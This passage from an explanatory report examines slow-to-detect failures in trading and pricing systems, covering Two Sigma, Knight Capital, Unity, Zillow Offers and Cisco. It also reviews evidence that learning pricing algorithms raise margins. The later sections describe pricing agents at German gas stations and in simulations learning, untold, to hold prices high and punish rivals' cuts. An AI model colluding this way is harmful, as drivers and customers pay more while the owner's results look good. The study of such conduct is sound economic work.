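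The SEC and federal prosecutors accuse Jian Wu, a researcher who built the models, of making the changes to raise his own pay. A model altered to copy a good forecast also forecasts well, so it can look successful without contributing anything new. Wu's pay was $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million for 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). If the allegations are true, his pay changed a great deal while the problem was going on, but in the direction that managers like to see.

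The SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma found that some funds and accounts had made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others fell short by about $165 million. Clients as a group came out more than $235 million ahead, so even a cumulative-sum test on the firm's total return would have shown no shortfall. Clients in the funds that fell short were still worse off, because the gains went to other clients.

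Two Sigma found the changes in August 2023, after 21 months, by monitoring the database that stored the parameters. Unlike a check based on returns, a program that compares each live parameter with its approved value needs no statistics, and it could have reported the first change on the day it was made, in November 2021. It would work less well if researchers often changed live models for good reasons. Wu has stated in court papers that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If so, the program would have produced a long list of differences every day.

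In 2019, more than two years before the first change, staff had warned the firm that many employees had unrestricted access to the database. ThinkAdvisor reports that the SEC found Two Sigma waited four years to deal with the problem. Wu has blamed the firm's weak controls on a feud between the two founders, and the firm acknowledged in a March 2023 filing that their disagreements were affecting employees' ability to do important research and engineering work.

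The firm told investors in October 2023, about two months after the discovery, and put the damage at $170 million. It later repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and in the 2025 settlement it agreed to pay another $90 million in penalties.

Wu's own case is still open. A September 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Manhattan, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, lists one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested his models on misleading data and made more unauthorized changes to hide what he had done after the firm found out.

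The SEC is separately suing Wu for repayment, a penalty and a ban from acting as an investment adviser. Wu has denied responsibility and attributed any losses to Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls". Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and as of early December 2026, news outlets do not appear to have reported an arrest. The government also wants to seize his Manhattan apartment, according to the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

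If everything in the indictment is true, this was sabotage rather than an accident. But many people could edit the same parameters, and a careless edit would have had the same effect on trading and been no easier to detect from the funds' returns.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. Its router SMARS split large "parent" orders from other parts of the firm into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure of 1 August 2012 to a series of decisions that began nine years earlier.

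In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. The code included a counter that stopped child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, using the same on-off switch. A technician forgot one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server, the switch still turned on Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

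The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of Knight employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of this kind, so the failure went unnoticed until the market opened.

After 9:30, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders that reached the forgotten server into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades left Knight with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of them.

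Knight's senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. Knight then spent most of the 45 minutes looking for their source. The positions were building up in an account that also held trades from other sources, which made them hard to trace. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause.

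At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made matters worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too. Suspecting the new code was reasonable, since it was the most obvious change, but testing that guess on a live system was expensive.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so employees had to memorize it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. A working hard limit would have stopped the orders within about a second, and Knight would have lost perhaps $170,000 if the loss had built up evenly. The limit might also have halted legitimate trades through the same account.

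Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized the firm for fixing only that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. According to the SEC (2013), the case was its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

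### Loss rates and delays compared

| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault causes losses | April 2007 to autumn 2009 | November 2021 to August 2023 | 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 |
| Time until someone notices | 26 months | 21 months | Almost none after the market opens |
| First clear evidence | New model gives different results from the old one | Changed parameters in a database | Huge positions on a screen |
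| Loss | $217 million | $165 million, with larger gains elsewhere | Over $460 million |
| Average rate of loss | $7 million a month | $8 million a month | $10 million a minute |

AXA Rosenberg's clients lost in an average day roughly what Knight lost in a second and a half, but Knight's total loss was only about twice as large. The clients' losses were hard to notice among the ordinary ups and downs of the stock market, so they could continue for more than two years.

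Knight noticed its fault sooner than the other two firms because the fault produced an enormous volume of trades that should not have existed at all. Better monitoring does not explain the difference, since Knight relied on a screen that had no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. At the other two firms, the fault produced ordinary trades in the wrong proportions. To recognize those as wrong, someone needed to know what the model would have done without the fault. AXA Rosenberg's employee had a second model for comparison, and Two Sigma could compare the live parameters with the approved ones.

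The table also depends on what counts as the start of a fault. Knight broke Power Peg in 2005 and could have discovered this with a test at any time in the next seven years. If measured from 2005, Knight's delay is the longest of the three. But its broken code did no harm until the switch activated it, whereas AXA Rosenberg's error affected portfolios from the beginning.

### Cases that never reach a regulator

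The faults in these cases lasted about two years, but enforcement cases are too heavily filtered a sample to show how long faults in trading models typically last. A fault that an engineer catches in the first week costs little and seldom interests a regulator, so hardly anyone outside the firm hears of it.

This effect could be strong, as a simple example shows. Suppose that faults like AXA Rosenberg's last three months on average, and that a fault is equally likely to be discovered in any week, however long it has been running. Suppose also that the SEC takes up only faults that last more than 14 months, which would cost about $100 million at $7 million a month. Fewer than one fault in a hundred would then lead to a case. The faults in the published cases would have lasted 17 months on average, while half of all faults would have ended in just over two months.

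Whether a failure appears in an SEC order depends on whether the firm committed a violation, as well as on the size of the loss. A programming error is not a violation in itself. AXA Rosenberg hid its error, Two Sigma left a known weakness open for years, and Knight lacked controls that a rule required. A money manager that found a programming error, fixed it the same day and repaid its clients might never appear in an order. Misconduct is therefore probably more common in the published cases than in trading model failures overall.

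The number of cases also depends on what regulators look for. The SEC (2012) described its actions against AXA Rosenberg and its founder as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. Money managers had been using such models for decades by then, and some of those models had very likely contained serious errors. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the SEC's approach as "quality over quantity". If the agency brings fewer cases of this kind in the next few years, that won't show that trading models have become more reliable.

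Faults that nobody finds are also missing from the regulators' record, and AXA Rosenberg's was nearly one of them. Rosenberg wanted to correct the error when the new Risk Model came out. If the employee had not compared the two versions, the replacement might have removed the error without anyone learning of it. Clients would have been left with two years of poor returns and only the financial crisis to explain them. Faults that make money are even less likely to be found, because no client complains about them.

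The orders are limited evidence even for the cases they cover. AXA Rosenberg, its founder and Knight all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them. The account of what happened inside AXA Rosenberg also relies a good deal on one senior executive who knew the models well and volunteered to cooperate. The SEC chose not to charge him, partly in return for that help. Without such a witness, investigators may find it much harder to establish who knew what and when.

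Slow faults are less likely than fast ones to become public. A failure like Knight's moves stock prices within minutes and is almost impossible to keep secret, so the public record of such failures is probably close to complete. An error like AXA Rosenberg's becomes public only if someone finds it, someone else reports it and a regulator decides to act. The small number of known slow faults is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

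## Pricing, bidding and ordering failures disclosed in quarterly results

A regulator may never hear of a slow fault, but US public companies have to report their results every quarter, and investors ask why when the results are disappointing. In 2001 the network-equipment maker Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory, even though it could close its books in a day. In 2021 the property website Zillow closed its house-buying business and blamed unpredictable prices. In 2022 the software company Unity told investors that its advertising system had lost accuracy.

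### Unity: a record quarter with a fault in it

Unity makes software for building video games, and its Operate division earns much of its money from ads inside games. Unity's Audience PinPointer tool uses machine learning to choose which players see an advertiser's ads. On 10 May 2022, Unity told investors that a fault in its platform had made PinPointer less accurate. Some of the data used to train the tool's models had also lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer.

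Unity described a loss of accuracy rather than an outage. An inaccurate tool can keep showing ads, but to players who are less likely to respond, so revenue falls. Unity's Operate business had a strong January, then slowed sharply in February and March.

This was almost invisible in Unity's total revenue for the quarter, which rose 36% from a year earlier, to $320 million, the top of the company's forecast range. Operate's revenue grew 26%, to $184 million, while Create's grew 65%, to $116 million. If both divisions had grown 36%, Operate would have brought in about $15 million more and Create about $20 million less. This comparison is rough, because Operate might have grown more slowly than Create anyway, but it shows how easily strong growth in one division can hide a bad quarter in another.

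In its press release, Unity (2022) announced the highest quarterly revenue in its history but lowered its forecast for the year. It had expected full-year revenue to grow by up to 36% and now expected 22% to 28%. It forecast second-quarter revenue of $290 million to $295 million, less than its revenue in the first quarter.

Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million of revenue in 2022. It expected roughly 60% of that ($66 million) in the second quarter, 30% ($33 million) in the third and 10% ($11 million) in the fourth. The estimate includes nothing for February and March, when the problem was already slowing revenue, so the full cost was probably somewhat higher.

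Most of the expected cost therefore came after Unity knew about the problem. At the invented coffee chain, the bad orders stop as soon as someone corrects the software. Unity had to rebuild its data, retrain and improve its models, and then wait for customers to increase their spending again. It also moved engineers to the repair, which delayed several products meant to bring in revenue. The $110 million seems to include those delays, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the original fault or from the bad customer data.

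Unity did not say when the fault began or when the company discovered it. The slowdown implies that it had begun by some point in February. Managers with monthly accounts would have seen a weak February by early March, about two months before the public heard of it. If the fault began on 1 February, investors learned of it 98 days later.

Those managers could not have identified the fault from a weak month alone. They could easily have blamed Apple, which had recently disrupted mobile advertising generally by restricting the tracking of iPhone users. Those restrictions had also made advertisers more dependent on PinPointer, so the fault cost more than it would have before.

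Chief executive John Riccitiello admitted that "we built more for growth and less for resiliency". Unity was adding monitoring, alerts and recovery systems to deal promptly with bad data. This suggests that its existing checks had not dealt with the bad data promptly, though Unity did not describe those checks.

### Zillow Offers: the write-down and the official reason

Zillow started Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy houses directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them. Drawing on a complaint by investors, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) describes how Zillow priced a house. The process began with the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a house's current value. A pricing expert adjusted it, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February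 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets, without the expert's adjustment.

On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting its workforce by about a quarter. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not bought yet. Zillow had stopped signing new purchase agreements two weeks earlier, but it still had to complete the existing ones.

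Chief executive Rich Barton said the unpredictability in forecasting house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". He added that continuing to expand the business would have made Zillow's earnings and balance sheet too volatile.

Until the write-down, little in Zillow's accounts distinguished the loss from the ordinary cost of growing fast. The Homes segment, which contained Zillow Offers, lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Without the write-down it would have lost about $118 million, almost exactly what it lost in the first half of the year. Its revenue was more than six times as high as a year earlier. Like the coffee chain's stock, the overpriced houses stayed in the accounts at cost until the write-down.

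### Project Ketchup

Investors who sued Zillow later that month allege instead that managers deliberately raised offers above the figures that the software and the pricing analysts produced. No court has decided whether this is true.

According to the complaint, Zillow's models underestimated how fast house prices were rising in early 2021, so its offers were too low and it bought fewer houses than planned. Barton wanted to buy 5,000 a month by 2024. Managers responded with a program to catch up, called Project Ketchup.

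The investors allege that managers added an average of 4% to 8% to offers across all markets from late May or early June until August 2021. Some former employees put the extra payment at up to $100,000 a house. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 houses a quarter in the two quarters before the increases and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after they began.

Higher offers may have looked reasonable at the time. In September 2021 Zillow's chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told a conference that the company wanted its result on each house to stay within 2% of zero. In the second quarter it had made 5.76%, and he attributed a good part of that to rising house prices. A company aiming to break even could afford to offer more with that margin. Subtracting the alleged 4% to 8% would have left between a profit of 1.76% and a loss of 2.24%, which is close to the target range. The managers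 can't have had the final second-quarter figure in early June, but they could see the sales coming in.

This reasoning is flawed because the profit on a sale reflects an offer made months earlier. Suppose Zillow bought a house for $400,000 in January, expecting its price to rise 4% by May, and it rose 10%. Zillow would have made $24,000 more than it planned. If managers then added $24,000 to the next offer on a similar house, they would be betting on another 10% rise. If prices rose only 4% this time, as the model had predicted, the higher offer would leave Zillow $24,000 worse off. The lagging indicator would then have helped cause the loss as well as hide it.

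Sellers make this worse because they can compare Zillow's offer with what they might get elsewhere. An owner who knows about a damp basement that isn't reflected in the model's estimate is especially likely to accept. Raising every offer by the same percentage therefore attracts more of the houses Zillow was already overpaying for.

The investors also allege that Zillow tried to save money by cutting renovation work and the rates it paid contractors. Contractors started refusing jobs, and unfinished houses piled up. This would also have slowed feedback on Zillow's pricing, because an unfinished house has no resale price yet. Zillow reported that limited renovation and resale capacity had kept third-quarter revenue in its Homes segment at $1.2 billion, below the $1.45 billion it had forecast.

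The sums are roughly consistent with the investors' account. The complaint alleges a total loss of up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 houses, or up to about $32,000 a house, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024). Zillow was reportedly trying to sell about 7,000 of them for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. Raising the offer on a $400,000 house by 4% to 8% costs $16,000 to $32,000, so the alleged increases were large enough to explain between half and all of the loss. This doesn't prove that they caused it, because a model that overestimated prices by the same amount would have produced the same loss, and Zillow kept buying houses after August, when the increases allegedly ended.

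Zillow has acknowledged in court that it did not rely on its algorithms alone. Its lawyers argued that adjusting a pricing model is not really different from adjusting the prices it produces. In Zillow's *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, filed in August 2026, they describe the manual adjustments as a way to react better to volatile prices. They also maintain that the pricing models and the renovation process improved, but that later data showed the improvements were too small to save the business.

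The lawyers have a point about the accounts, because a house costs the same whether a model or a manager adds $20,000 to the offer. But who raised the offer matters for preventing the next loss. If the models failed, Zillow needed to improve its forecasts or risk less money on them. Better forecasts would have made little difference if managers overruled models that were roughly right, and Zillow would have needed a limit on how far anyone could raise an offer.

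### When Zillow's managers and investors could have known

If the allegations are true, senior managers chose to make the higher offers and so knew about them from the beginning. A former employee recalled managers announcing the offers at a planning meeting in May or June 2021. Another recalled that someone asked Barton about the backlog of houses at an all-hands meeting in July or August. He allegedly replied that Zillow was working on a plan that could involve slowing or stopping its purchases.

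The investors' evidence that Zillow knew the offers would lose money is weaker than their evidence that it knew about the offers. Zillow's reply brief mentions their claim that executives had internal misgivings about the models' accuracy. Zillow's lawyers answered that outside analysts had written about its forecasting problems seven times without affecting the share price.

On 5 August Zillow attributed its higher home purchases to better pricing models and strong demand from sellers. On 17 October Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop buying homes for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labor and supplies. It did not mainly blame its inability to predict prices until 2 November, 15 days later.

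Analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, had already reported on 31 October that Zillow was listing many houses for less than it had paid. They could tell without seeing Zillow's accounts, by comparing each house's purchase price with its listing price. Zillow could have run the same comparison every day, but only for houses it had finished renovating and listed, unless someone estimated resale prices during the renovation.

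The full announcement came about five months after the higher offers allegedly began in early June. According to Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, Zillow's shares fell 32% over two days in November. The fall began after news that most of its houses were worth less than it had paid and that it was looking to sell 7,000 of them. Zillow then announced the closure.

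### Five years in court

The case, *Jaeger v. Zillow*, covers people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. It concerns what Zillow told them, because losing money on houses is not illegal. In December 2022 the judge let most of the claims proceed. He had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, so his ruling means only that they were plausible. In August 2024 he allowed the investors to sue as a group, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025).

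Zillow then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. It argued that its announcements in the autumn of 2021 had not corrected its earlier statements, because the announcements never mentioned the manual adjustments, and that the fall in its share price therefore couldn't show how investors would have reacted to hearing about those adjustments in August. The Ninth Circuit had taken a broader view, writing that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired", as quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*.

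On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal in *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*. A trial was due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, but on 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash without admitting wrongdoing. It expects insurance to cover about $48 million, as Stempel reports.

A judge still has to approve the settlement. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, explains that class members will also be able to object or opt out. If the settlement goes through, there will be no trial, and a court will probably never decide how much of the loss came from Project Ketchup.

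### Opendoor as a comparison

Comparing Zillow with Opendoor, a larger company in the same business, is a rough test of how much the housing market contributed to Zillow's losses. Opendoor bought more than 15,000 houses in the third quarter of 2021, the quarter in which Zillow overpaid. US house prices at the time were nearly a fifth higher than a year earlier and still rising, though more slowly than in the spring. Opendoor took no comparable write-down and made a small profit in the first quarter of 2022, by which time it had sold many of those houses.

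Opendoor did not lose heavily on houses it bought in the same months as Zillow, which suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow's loss and that Zillow's own offers were too high, whether its models or its managers had set them. The two companies bought different houses and did not operate in all the same cities, so the comparison can't show how much of the $304 million loss was due to the market.

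A year later, Opendoor wrote down its houses by $573 million, or roughly 9%, for the third quarter of 2022. Mortgage rates had risen from about 3% to about 7% since the start of the year, and house prices had begun to fall in many cities. Opendoor had no known equivalent of Project Ketchup, yet its write-down was much larger than Zillow's for the third quarter of 2021.

A company that owns thousands of houses for months at a time can evidently lose hundreds of millions of dollars when the market turns, even if managers don't overrule the software. Barton's worry about volatility was therefore reasonable, and Zillow might well have lost money in 2022 if it had stayed in the business. But volatility explains the decision to close Zillow Offers better than it explains the losses of 2021.

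Even Opendoor's loss may combine the fall in the market with a failure to react to it, and the accounts don't separate the two. Its shareholders also sued, alleging that its pricing software could not adjust to changing conditions as well as the company had claimed. If that is true, a better model would have lowered its offers sooner and reduced the write-down.

### Cisco: fast accounts and a bad forecast

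Unity's investors had to wait for a quarterly report, but faster accounts may not solve much of the problem. By 2001, Cisco was promoting what it called the "virtual close", the ability to close its books within a day, and its managers could look up orders, revenue and margins daily.

In April 2001 Cisco warned investors that it would write off excess inventory, and in May it reported a charge of about $2.2 billion. Its revenue had fallen from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion in a single quarter. The company said demand had dropped suddenly. During the parts shortages of 2000 it had stocked up on components and signed long-term commitments to buy more, which left it with far more than it expected to use in the next 12 months.

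Journalists soon added two causes that Cisco's explanation did not emphasize. Customers facing long waits in 2000 had ordered the same equipment from several suppliers, planning to cancel the extra orders once the first delivery arrived. Cisco's partly automated forecasting also assumed that its rapid growth would continue. Both causes are plausible, but Cisco did not say how much of the charge came from duplicate orders, poor forecasts or a real fall in demand, so any percentage for one of them would be a guess. The real fall was certainly large, since many of Cisco's customers were internet and telecom companies that had run out of money.

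Daily accounts don't help much against duplicate orders. Suppose customers need 1,000 switches a month, and half of those orders reach Cisco twice because the customer has asked two resellers. The books correctly show 1,500 orders. Closing them daily instead of quarterly lets managers see that number sooner, but they still can't tell from the books that 500 of the orders will disappear. When parts become plentiful again, customers stop ordering twice, and orders fall by a third even if customers need as many switches as before. Customers also cancel duplicates that are still waiting to be filled, so orders fall even further for a while.

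If a forecasting program has learned from the months of inflated orders, it will recommend buying parts for 1,500 switches or more. Each component can work as intended here, too. The order system counts orders, the forecasting program extends the trend, and the purchasing department buys the recommended parts.

Tracking the ratio of stock to sales might have helped Cisco. Its inventory roughly doubled in the six months to late January 2001, while its quarterly revenue grew by less than a fifth, so the ratio rose well before the write-down, as it does at the coffee chain. But Cisco had good reason to hold more stock, because it had been losing sales for lack of parts. Managers who saw the ratio rise could have taken it as evidence that their plan was working.

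Cisco's executives could fairly reply that without daily accounts they would have noticed the fall in demand even later. The company took the charge in the same quarter that revenue collapsed, which is quick compared with many write-downs, but by then it had already bought the parts or promised to buy them. Faster accounts mean that sales are reported sooner, but they don't shorten the months between buying a component, or a house, and finding out whether it will sell at a profit.

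### Who chooses the explanation

| | Unity | Zillow Offers | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem begins | By February 2022 | Late May or early June 2021 (alleged) | During the parts shortages of 2000 |
| Insiders could have known | Early March, from February's revenue | July or August, from the backlog (alleged) | By late January 2001, from the growth in inventory |
| Public learns | 10 May 2022 | 17 October to 2 November 2021 | April 2001 |
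| Size | About $110 million of lost revenue | $304 million written down, $240 million to $265 million more expected | About $2.2 billion written down |
| Company's explanation | Mostly its own mistakes, under repair | Unpredictable house prices | A sudden fall in demand |

The dates in the second row are the least reliable, because none of the companies published a record of who noticed what and when. The Zillow date comes from former employees whose accounts have not been tested at trial. The other two dates show only when a careful manager could have become suspicious.

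Managers usually know the most about what caused a loss, but they also have the most to gain from how they describe it. Citing an outside cause helps them because it suggests that nobody in charge made a mistake. Zillow pointed to house prices and Cisco to demand, while AXA Rosenberg blamed market volatility for poor returns that came partly from its own programming error. Such explanations are hard to disprove because they can be partly true.

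Unity's admission was only partly against its own interest. Investors had reason to worry that Apple's privacy rules had permanently damaged its advertising business, and a fault that engineers could fix by the end of the year was better news than that. Riccitiello called the problems "temporary and not structural". The explanation may well be correct, but Unity had a reason to prefer it.

Investors who sue have an incentive too, because US securities law requires them to show that executives intended to deceive them or were deliberately reckless. An honest forecasting error gives them no case, so their lawyers look for evidence that managers knew about the problem and have little reason to dwell on how hard the forecast was. In the Zillow case, both sides could be partly right, because prices were difficult to predict and managers may have raised the offers anyway.

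Company disclosures are more reliable about amounts than about causes, but even the amounts can depend on judgment. Zillow's $304 million write-down was the difference between what it had paid for houses and its "current estimates of future selling prices". Those estimates were uncertain, because Zillow announced the same day that it could not forecast house prices well enough to stay in the business.

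Small losses rarely appear in these disclosures. Unity had to explain its fault because the expected cost, about 8% of the year's revenue, forced it to lower its forecast. A fault a tenth as large would have cost $11 million. Investors would probably never have heard of it, because the loss would have fitted within the $75 million range of Unity's new forecast for the year.

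## Pricing algorithms whose harm shows up as higher profit

Unity, Zillow and Cisco had to explain themselves to investors because their results got worse. A pricing agent can also do harm that improves its owner's results, because customers pay higher prices. Most of the evidence comes from economists, who have studied gas stations from the outside and run pricing programs against each other in simulated markets.

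### How two sellers can settle on a high price

Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road, and each lets an agent set its *margin*, the price of a liter minus its wholesale cost. Each station sells 8,000 liters a day, minus 600 for every cent of its own margin and plus 400 for every cent of its rival's.

| Margin at station A | Margin at station B | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
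|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 10 cents | €600 | €600 |
| 15 cents | 15 cents | €750 | €750 |
| 12 cents | 15 cents | €816 | €570 |
| 12 cents | 12 cents | €672 | €672 |

Ten cents is the competitive margin because, when one station charges 10 cents, the other would earn less by charging anything else. A company that owned both stations would charge 20 cents.

If both stations are at 15 cents and A cuts to 12, A earns €66 a day more until B reacts. If B's manager takes a week to match the cut, A gains €462. A then earns €78 a day less than it did at 15 cents, so it takes almost six days to lose that gain. If an agent at B matches the cut within an hour, A gains €2.75 in the first hour and loses €3.25 in every hour after that. An agent at A that tries this a few times will learn not to cut its price.

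Reaching a 15-cent margin is harder, since a station that raises its margin from 10 to 15 cents on its own earns only €450 a day. But agents that experiment will sometimes try high prices in the same hours by chance, and both then record higher profits. Algorithms may also sustain high prices without learning. In the theoretical model of *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), sellers can change their prices much more often than they can change their algorithms. Each seller's algorithm therefore commits it for a while to a way of responding to the other, and both earn more than they would under competition.

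At 15 cents, each station's profit is 25% higher than at 10. Its sales fall by a sixth, but few managers would complain. A cumulative-sum test for missing profit would stay close to zero. Drivers lose about €550 a day. They pay €500 more for the fuel they still buy, and lose about €50 by going without some fuel they would have bought at the lower price.

### Higher margins at German gas stations

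The best-known evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German gas stations. German stations have had to report every price change to a public agency in real time since 2013, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017. Stations did not have to report whether they used the software, so the economists inferred its use from the stations' prices.

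Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), a summary of the version the journal accepted. The economists used four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they looked for the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply, known as a *structural break*. They counted a station as an adopter if it had breaks in at least two markers within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017.

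Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins for unrelated reasons. The economists therefore used an *instrument*, something that makes adoption more likely but should affect margins only through adoption. They chose adoption by the brand's headquarters, which they estimated from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. If Shell's headquarters helps its stations pay for the software, for example, that help doesn't depend on one local manager's ambition. The instrument would fail if a brand introduced the software and told its stations to charge more at the same time.

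Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but stations with no local competitor saw no significant gain. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. This pattern is the strongest part of the study, because better demand prediction alone or an order from headquarters to charge more should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

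Clark and Ershov also found that once every station in a market had adopted a pricing algorithm, a station was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Stations A and B behave the same way when they stay at 15 cents.

The size of the rise is less certain than the pattern. The abstract of the 2024 article gives no percentage. For markets where both stations adopted, a 2020 working paper by Assad put the rise at 28%, and a January 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues put it at 38%. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) still attributes the older 28% figure to the 2024 article. A range of 30% to 40% is a reasonable summary. In the 2021 draft, the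 38% rise came to 3.2 cents a liter, or €1.60 on a 50-liter tank, which hardly any driver would notice.

The delay before margins rose is even less certain. According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted, which the economists took as a sign that the algorithms were learning. Clark and Ershov leave this out of their 2023 summary. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes the later version as showing a gradual rise over a couple of years, which fits a slow start but does not confirm the one-year figure. The draft's data ended in December 2018, so a station that adopted in mid-2017 and whose margins rose a year later would have shown only about six months of higher margins.

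### Adoption that nobody observed

The study's main weakness is that it had no direct data on which stations used the software. Companies rarely disclose this, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. The 2021 draft used three markers to infer adoption and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The accepted version used four and classified about 20%, so changing the definition reduced the number of stations counted as adopters by about a third.

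The markers may also pick up changes other than adoption. If one station starts changing its price ten times a day, the manager across the road may begin to respond more often by hand, and the study could then count both stations as adopters. This matters most in small markets, where the study found the largest effect. The breaks cluster in the months when the software went on sale, which supports the study, but anything else that changed German fuel pricing that summer could have produced a similar cluster.

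Sweden's competition authority ordered fuel companies to supply information, so Richard Friberg of the Stockholm School of Economics knew the exact day each station switched on its AI pricing. His report for the authority, *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (2024), found that the AI stations changed their prices much more often than comparable stations, in smaller steps, and had somewhat lower margins. Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* (2025) adds that the AI stations did charge relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand.

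Although Sweden has better data on adoption, its result conflicts less with the German one than it seems to. Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, all in one chain, so they probably seldom competed with other stations using AI. German stations whose competitors had not adopted AI did not raise their margins either. The Swedish stations also began using AI in 2022, and the data end in August 2023, which may be too early to see an effect that takes a year or two.

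### Experiments with learning algorithms

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment that started much of the recent research. Pricing programs competed in a simulated market using *Q-learning*, an old method. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price will be, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random. It then uses the profit it made to update only the estimate for that price and those previous prices. With 15 possible prices per seller, the table has 3,375 estimates.

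The product's cost is set at 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92 and earn 50% more profit than at the competitive price. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. They also appeared to punish price cuts. If one program cut its price, the other charged low prices for several periods and then gradually returned to the high price.

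The high prices are easy to reproduce. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million steps each. Their prices averaged 0.668 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, which would be about 1.77 in Calvano's market. The paper also reproduced the apparent punishment.

But in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by changing its behavior while its partner's stayed the same. In those pairs, the punishment was therefore too weak to make the high price the best choice for both programs, and at least one had not found the more profitable option. However, the count includes gains of any size, and a program may never find an improvement worth almost nothing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning can keep prices high in several ways, including "naive collusion", which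 involves no punishment.

The usual objection to applying these experiments to real markets is that the programs learn too slowly. They needed about a million periods to settle. German gas stations changed their prices about once an hour on average, and at that rate a million periods would take about 114 years.

Frick tested whether newer algorithms learn faster. His programs use *soft actor-critic*, a method in which neural networks estimate how profit depends on price. After trying a price of 1.60, such a program also updates its estimate for 1.61, whereas Q-learning treats the two prices as unrelated. Frick's programs could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of the simulations, punishment made undercutting unprofitable. In the rest, a program could usually gain only hundredths of a percent by undercutting. High prices would be harder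 for real sellers to reach, because the simulation leaves out fluctuating demand, changing costs and new competitors.

### Experiments with language models

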